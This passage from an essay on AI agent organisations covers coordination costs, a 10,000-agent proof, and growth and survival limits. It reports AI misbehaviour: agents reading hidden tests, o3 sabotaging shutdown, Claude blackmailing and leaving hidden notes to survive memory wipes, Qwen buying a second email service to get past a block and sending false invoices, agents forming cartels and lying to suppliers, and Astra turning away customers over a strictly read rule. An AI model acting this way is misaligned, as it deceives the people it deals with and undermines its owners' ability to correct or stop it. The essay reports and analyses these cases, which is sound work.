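pairs, which is 28 for eight agents, 496 for 32 and almost 50 million for 10,000. A central coordinator reduces the number of links, as a head office or a shared standard does for firms, but then has to read all the reports.

Real teams don't use every possible link between agents. Destefanis and Aste (2026), in *When Agents Coordinate*, recorded the messages and shared files in 1,902 runs in which up to 16 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote software. When each agent held one part of a specification, nearly every pair communicated. When each agent wrote different steps in a chain, most needed to communicate with only a few others. On a chain of 16 steps, the number of messages rose from 21 with four agents to 47 with eight, and was still 47 with sixteen because the agents switched to messaging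 the whole team at once. This reduces writing more than reading, since each message to the team still has fifteen readers.

Agents that hold no part of the specification can add to the message traffic. In some teams of eight, only four agents held part of it. The other four sent 62 percent of the messages because they had to ask for everything.

Shared files made some of this talk unnecessary. When Destefanis and Aste required teams of eight to coordinate through files, the agents wrote about 42 percent fewer tokens on the shared specification. On the chain, where files already carried most of the information, the same rule led agents to write about 10 percent more tokens.

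More discussion didn't always help. Teams of two and four agents wrote an eight-step invoicing program correctly in nine runs out of ten. Teams of eight, with one step each, failed all ten times, because they never agreed whether to round the figures at each step or once at the end. They discussed rounding in every run. The specification did settle the question, but it did so through instructions to two different agents, and neither was responsible for the decision. Size alone can't explain the failure, because teams of sixteen completed the 16-step program in all 20 runs. (These success rates may be too high, since agents went looking for the hidden tests and sometimes read them.)

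### How 10,000 agents divided a proof

In September 2026 OpenAI used a far larger team to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. The problem is whether the equations for fluid flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit. A group of about 10,000 agents proved that they can, 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first agents. Another model then took 17 hours to put the proof into a form that a computer could check.

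OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the company divided its agents into groups, let the agents within each group communicate, and gave different groups different versions of the problem. Some groups looked for a proof that the flow always stays smooth, and others for a proof that it can break down. Later, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. When a team of nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, OpenAI moved agents from other mathematical problems to Navier–Stokes. People therefore still did some of the work of a head office, such as choosing projects and moving agents between them.

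The agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens while working on Navier–Stokes. With 10,000 agents, that is about 270 messages each, or three an hour. The agents wrote about 48,000 tokens for every message they sent, so they seem to have done most of their work alone. If every message had a single recipient, no more than about 5 percent of the possible pairs could have exchanged a message. These figures are rough because the totals may include other groups that worked on the problem.

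Mathematics suits this kind of organisation because one success is enough and a computer can check it. If each of 1,000 independent approaches has a one-in-1,000 chance of working, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one will, and the failures do no harm. By contrast, a car with one good part and 999 bad ones is useless. The agents did more than make independent attempts, however, since they built on each other's ideas.

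The proof shows that a team of 10,000 agents can do valuable work, but not that 10,000 was the best size. Nobody reported a run in which 1,000 agents, or a single agent, used the same model and the same number of tokens. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* quotes an OpenAI researcher's estimate that the computing cost several million dollars. Simon Willison (2026), in a blog post with the same title as OpenAI's, calculated that the tokens for all the problems OpenAI attempted would cost $15 million at the public price of its GPT-6 Astra model. The agents also had a head start, because their proof relied heavily on a strategy that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed, and OpenAI began the project after hearing rumours that someone else had solved a Millennium problem.

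Agents can also coordinate without being told to. *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (Axios, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the evaluation group METR found coordination among about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work independently.

### Costs that better agents could avoid

Some measured coordination costs arise because agents are bad at working together. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, used puzzles that a single agent could usually solve, and gave each of two copies of the same model half of the facts. The pairs nearly always did worse than one copy with all the facts. The success rate fell by about half for the weakest models and by less for stronger ones. Agents invented facts, didn't ask their partners for missing ones, failed to put the two halves together, or accepted an answer without reworking it. Telling them to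 avoid these four mistakes recovered about 38 percent of the loss.

In principle, the pairs could have avoided almost all of this loss. The puzzles were short enough for one agent to copy its half into a message, and the other could then have solved the whole puzzle alone. Dividing the puzzle therefore accounts for very little of the loss, and the rest comes from how current models converse. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) likewise reports that two models working together on code do worse than one.

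A shared instruction doesn't guarantee cooperation either. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* describes an experiment in which agents were told to maximise the group's revenue and could help each other without giving anything up. Groups using OpenAI's o3 model reached only 17 percent of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50 percent. Several of the more capable models withheld information even though they gained nothing by it. Small rewards for sharing improved their results. This is some evidence against Dai's claim that copies would share goals, though he was thinking of agents that really want the same thing, and an instruction may not give agents the same goals.

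Copies of a model can sometimes guess what the others will do, which gives them an advantage over strangers. In *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026), agents had to decide who would give way when their plans conflicted, usually because they had chosen the same goal. With five of the seven models tested, they agreed in the first round more than 90 percent of the time. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) found that copies often beat the standard game-theory prediction in two-player games without messages, but coordinated far less reliably in larger teams.

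### Costs that any divided system must pay

Better cooperation won't remove the delay when one step has to wait for another. If a share s of a job consists of steps that only one agent at a time can do, and n agents divide the rest perfectly, they finish faster than one agent by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

If a tenth of the work can't be divided among agents, ten agents are about 5 times as fast as one, and 10,000 are still not quite 10 times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and it holds even if messages take no time or compute.

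No agent in a large team can know everything the others have found, either. The Navier–Stokes agents wrote about 13 million tokens each on average. An agent that read as much as it wrote would see about one ten-thousandth of the team's output. Faster models might not raise that share, because the other agents would write more too. Someone has to choose what each agent reads, and whoever chooses faces the same difficulty as Kaldor's coordinator, because they can't read everything either.

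Mathematicians can sometimes prove how large such costs must be. *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2025) derives nearly matching upper and lower bounds for teams built from transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. No way of organising the team can bring the cost below the lower bound, as long as the assumptions hold. The costs of a particular way of communicating are less fundamental. Kim and colleagues suggest that models might one day share their internal calculations directly rather than in words, which could make messages more efficient and lose less information.

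Because copies tend to share mistakes, each one added to a team also contributes less than the last. If the errors of any two agents have a correlation of r, averaging the estimates of n agents is only as good as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With r at 0.2, ten agents are worth 3.6 independent ones, and 10,000 are worth just under five. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a way to estimate from a small trial whether a team has a ceiling of this kind. An owner could raise the ceiling by mixing different models, but might then lose some of the shared goals that made copies attractive.

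These costs would limit an AI organisation most if all its agents worked on one problem whose parts were closely connected. In most of the experiments, the job stays the same while the team grows, so the agents eventually run out of useful things to do. A firm can take on more jobs as it grows, as Walmart did by opening more stores. If each store needed 20 agents and sent head office one short report a day, doubling the number of stores would only double the number of reports, and the agents in one store would rarely need to contact those in another. Nobody seems to have tested how coordination costs rise when agents and jobs increase together at a scale close to that of a large firm.

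## How fast an AI agent could grow and how long it could last

Even if an AI agent's copies coordinated perfectly at any scale, the agent would need time to become large and would have to survive that long. Penrose thought that how fast a firm could grow depended on its experienced managers, because each newcomer takes up some of their time. Copying a trained model takes almost none of their time, so f/a, her limit on growth, becomes very large and some other input determines the growth rate. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Patel suggests that one more copy of a top engineer would cost pennies and that computing power would be the scarce input.

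An agent's growth depends on how many copies it can run at once, because a stored copy does no work. Running them takes chips, electricity and money, and someone has to build the data centre and connect it to the grid.

### Growth capped by hardware

The International Energy Agency projected in November 2026 that the world's data centres will use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. They used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds*, so the projection implies growth of about 16 percent a year. AI facilities account for about three-quarters of the increase, or some 390 terawatt-hours. The agency expects slow grid connections and shortages of memory, chip packaging and power equipment to hold back growth.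 In places such as Texas and Northern Virginia, planned projects need far more power than the grid can now supply, and some will never open.

Suppose an agent starts with 1,000 copies and doubles their number every month, and that each copy needs one kilowatt around the clock, including cooling. (These figures are invented.) The whole increase in electricity for AI up to 2030 could then run about 44 million copies. The agent would need all of it during its 16th month, when much of it wouldn't exist yet. After that, it could grow only as fast as the world built data centres, unless it took computers away from other users. If chips also did 40 percent more work per unit of electricity each year, the number of copies could rise by about 62 percent a year, doubling every 17 months instead of every month.

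This limit wouldn't affect a small agent. A thousand such copies would use about one part in 55,000 of the electricity that data centres used in 2025, so the agent could rent as many computers as it could afford. Hardware would limit only very large agents. Growth rates would therefore depend on size, and Gibrat's law would fail for such agents.

Which hardware is scarce also varies by location. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than its American rival Nvidia. An agent in China would probably run short of chips first, while one in Texas might wait longest for a grid connection.

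### Can experience be copied too?

In Penrose's account, newcomers had to learn how their firm worked. A copied model keeps everything it learned in training. Today's agents keep much of what they learn on the job in notes and records outside the model, but an owner can copy those files too, so the copy starts out knowing as much about the firm as the original. Patel quotes Branwen, who thinks successful companies haven't taken over every market because they are made of people and so can't clone themselves.

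However, the original may not know its own firm very well, and an exact copy would know no more. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year and typically writes 60 to 100 million tokens. An agent that can take in a million tokens at once can see only 1 or 2 percent of that output, and it has to rely on its notes for the rest. Luna, an AI agent that manages a shop in San Francisco, dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna had forgotten the policy it wrote itself.

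Written procedures seem to help. In *Project Vend* (2025), a version of Anthropic's Claude model ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. At first it quoted low prices and promised fast delivery without checking either. Anthropic then made it look up both before answering, and counted this among the changes that helped most. The company described such procedures as a kind of institutional memory. It also replaced the model twice while the shop stayed open, so at least some of the knowledge needed to run the shop must have been stored outside the model.

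Other advantages that come with experience can't be copied. A supplier who gives credit to one shop may not give it to a new one, and regular customers in San Francisco don't help a branch in London. Each new branch has to earn its own credit and regular customers, even if its manager is an exact copy.

### Businesses without enough customers

On 30 November 2026, the research company Andon Labs let three of the strongest public models start five real businesses each, with $1,000 per business. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that every one of them lost money.

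| Model | Sales | Average loss per business |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, the biggest loss, $503, came from a site that made two sales of funeral programmes. The losses exclude the cost of running the models. Astra came first because it spent little. It also turned paying customers away because it read a rule about delivery times too strictly. Fable sold $698 worth of goods and services but spent more than that on advertising. About 1.7 percent of the people who clicked on its advertisements bought something, compared with about 4 percent for a typical business run by people.

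Three days is a very short trial, and few human start-ups would make a profit that quickly either. But the trial suggests that the businesses were short of buyers, which more copies of the agents wouldn't have fixed. None of the businesses used up its $1,000, and each agent could create helper agents at any time.

Human time was also scarce. Astra filed 21 requests for human help, or about four per business. If each request had taken ten minutes, one person working eight-hour days could have handled the requests from about 34 such businesses. An agent that wanted to run thousands of them would have to hire and train people, so Penrose's limit would apply again.

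Agents that tried to find customers faster were limited by how much unwanted contact other people would tolerate. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each had $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. They earned nothing except $5 that one paid itself. The Qwen 3.8 model sent so many emails that it reached its provider's limit. It bought a second email service and sent 113 more messages before that service blocked it too. It then sent strangers 50 invoices, totalling $12,350, for work they hadn't ordered. Grok 4.5 sent so much advertising to job seekers that one of them complained publicly. Bottleneck Labs stopped both runs and cancelled the invoices.

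These agents could write messages much faster than a person, but their speed only made people and email companies refuse to deal with them sooner. They spent about $2,800 on running the models and $360 on everything else.

Starting with an existing business didn't help one AI agent much. In Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, the agent took over a phone app for 24 hours and spent much of the day looking for a way to reach customers. The app went from 61 users to 66 and earned no new revenue. An AI-run café in Stockholm has had longer to find customers. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café makes fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days running the model costs at least as much as the café takes in.

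### What the simulations show

Agents do much better in simulations, where customers turn up without advertising. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) describes the original test, in which every model had some runs that failed because it misread a delivery schedule, forgot an order or got stuck in a pointless loop. The failures didn't cluster around when the model's context filled up, so a lack of memory probably didn't cause them.

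The newest results are far better. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra turned $500 into an average of $15,515 over a simulated year, and the cheaper GPT-6 Sol reached $14,428. A year's run cost $810 with Astra and $104 with Sol, so Astra's lead shrinks from about $1,090 to $380 after computing costs. The best Grok result rose from $35 with Grok 4.3 to $10,537 with Grok 4.7.

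These scores show that agents can now manage stock, prices and suppliers for a long time without failing. They don't measure how fast an agent could grow, because the simulated agent starts with one machine and a location with passers-by. It can't open a second machine or enter another industry, as Walmart and Amazon did.

In Project Vend, the AI agent Claudius sold goods to Anthropic's own staff, and its loss-making weeks became rare in the second phase. Newer models, better search tools and records of what each item had cost all helped, and customers grew tired of pressing for discounts. But people still stocked the shelves and rescued the agent from its worst decisions. A similar business in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom went bankrupt after reporters talked the agent into giving away all its stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

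### Bankruptcy, lost staff and takeovers

A business run by an AI agent can run out of money like any other. In Vending-Bench 2, the simulation ends early if the agent fails to pay a daily fee of $2 for more than ten days in a row. But the agent might survive the bankruptcy of its business. A firm that can't pay wages loses its workers and what they know, whereas an agent's files can be stored very cheaply until someone pays to run it again.

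Agents also don't resign, retire or die of old age. Backups protect them against accidents too, as long as one accident can't reach every copy. Suppose an agent has n copies in different places, each with a yearly chance p of being lost, and that there is also a chance c of an event that destroys them all. Its yearly risk of disappearing is

c + (1 − c)pⁿ

If each of an agent's three copies has a 1 percent chance of being lost in a given year, and the losses are independent, the chance of losing all three that year is one in a million. If there is also a half percent yearly chance of an event that destroys every copy, the total risk is at least half a percent however many backups there are. The main threat to an agent with good backups would therefore be events that destroy all its copies at once.

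Listed companies disappear most often through takeovers. The buyer might keep the company's AI agent along with the factories and staff, or replace the agent with one of its own.

An owner can also shut an agent down, as Bottleneck Labs did in two of its runs. A more capable agent might resist. Hadfield and Koh cite tests in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its shutdown mechanism, and Claude tended to blackmail people it believed were trying to shut it down. These were experiments, but they suggest that an owner's decision may not always be enough to stop an agent.

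### Replacement by a newer model

An AI agent's owner can avoid the rigidity that Hannan and Freeman saw in old firms by replacing the model. By Andon Labs' estimate, the best score on Vending-Bench 2 has risen by about $822 a month, so the leading model is soon overtaken. Newer models aren't always better, though. Claude Opus 5.5 made $9,235, about $1,950 less than Opus 5.

Whether replacing an agent counts as its death depends on whether the business or the agent's goals are supposed to survive. Claudius's shop did better after Anthropic changed its model. But if an agent has goals of its own, its successor may not share them, so by instrumental convergence the old agent would have a reason to avoid being replaced. In a safety test that Hadfield and Koh mention, Claude expected its memory to be wiped and tried to leave hidden notes for later copies of itself.

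Frequent replacement would also limit how much an agent could accumulate, as early death does for firms. Suppose agents double their money every year and face a constant risk of replacement, with half replaced within four months. On average, they would have 1.5 times their original money when their owners replaced them. If half lasted at least two years instead, that average would have no limit. Replacement would matter less if each successor inherited both the money and the goals.

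### The withdrawal of June 2026

A provider or a government can stop every copy of an agent on the same day. On 12 June 2026, the United States government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those inside the country and Anthropic's own employees. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that it received the order at 5:21 p.m. and had to disable both models abruptly for all customers. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the order itself didn't require a general shutdown, but Anthropic chose one to be sure of complying.

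According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic said the government was concerned about a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards against certain cybersecurity tasks, a problem the company called narrow. Other Anthropic models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available throughout. The Commerce Department later lifted the controls, and customers began to regain access on 1 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). By then Anthropic had worked with regulators on stronger safeguards, including a new classifier, a program that detects and blocks attempts at misuse (Kanchwala, *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*).

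An agent that ran only on Fable 5 would have stopped working for about 19 days, however well it was performing. Backups of its notes wouldn't have helped, because Anthropic controlled access to the model. Its owner could have moved it to Opus 4.8, but the agent would have been less capable and might have behaved differently. Few firms depend so completely on a single supplier that can cut them off within hours.

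The order worked because Anthropic controlled access to the models. An agent that ran on a model anyone can download, using computers rented from several companies, would be much harder to stop. Many Chinese models are available for download, and Andon Labs estimates that Chinese models trail Western ones by about 111 days on Vending-Bench 2. Governments could still act against the data centres, but they would first have to find out which ones were running copies of the agent.

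### The same mistake in every copy

Copies also fail together if they share a weakness. Suppose a chain has 1,000 shops, and each manager has a 1 percent chance every year of falling for a trick that ruins the shop. If the managers are different people who make independent mistakes, the chain loses about ten shops a year and carries on. If they are identical copies, a trick that works on one will probably work on all of them. In the extreme case, the average loss is still ten shops a year, but it comes from a 1 percent chance each year of losing all 1,000 at once.

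The risk could also grow with the chain. Each new shop gives swindlers another place to try tricks, and once one swindler finds a trick that works, others can use it at every shop.

Project Vend had a small version of this problem. Anthropic gave Claudius an AI manager called Seymour Cash, which ran on the same underlying model. Both were ready to agree to a contract to sell onions in January at a price fixed in advance, which American law has banned since 1958, until an employee warned them. Seymour approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Discounts fell by about 80 percent after Seymour arrived, but refunds tripled. Anthropic concluded that Seymour shared many of Claudius's blind spots.

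Mixing different models would make such failures less likely, but identical copies have the advantage that a single repair can reach all of them. A chain with 1,000 human managers has to retrain each one, and some will ignore the training. So a company of copies may be safer than a human firm from mistakes that do little damage the first time, but more vulnerable to any mistake that could ruin it at once.

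### Competition among agents

Other AI agents may be the most persistent limit on any single agent. Andon Labs tested three models alone and then had them run vending machines at the same location. Each model started with $500.

| Model | Final balance alone | Final balance in competition | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |
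| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |

Because AI models are easy to copy, this competition should be tougher. A firm with an exceptional manager has an advantage until someone hires her away, but every customer of an AI provider can rent the same model on the same day. Patel expects firms to rely instead on data and other knowledge that rivals can't get. He notes that General Motors could hire Tesla's engineers but could not take the driving records that trained Tesla's software. An agent with several years of records that rivals can't get might stay ahead of them even if they used an identical model.

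Agents could also agree not to compete. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its games against other agents, while Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time. Cartels among agents can be as unstable as those among people. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi, a Chinese model. Simpler software can collude too. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which pricing programs learned to keep prices high without being told to, and evidence from German petrol stations after they began using such programs in 2017.

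Agents may also gain an advantage by cheating the people they trade with. All three models in the table lied to suppliers. In one run, Opus 5.5 paid $1.35 for each soda but told another supplier it was paying $1.00, and that supplier matched the false price. In a real market, suppliers might find out and refuse to sell to the agent or any copy of it again. If they couldn't tell one agent from another, honest agents would suffer as well.

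Competition limits individual AI agents much more than it limits them as a group. The three competing machines finished with a total of $26,554, nearly twice what the best model earned alone.
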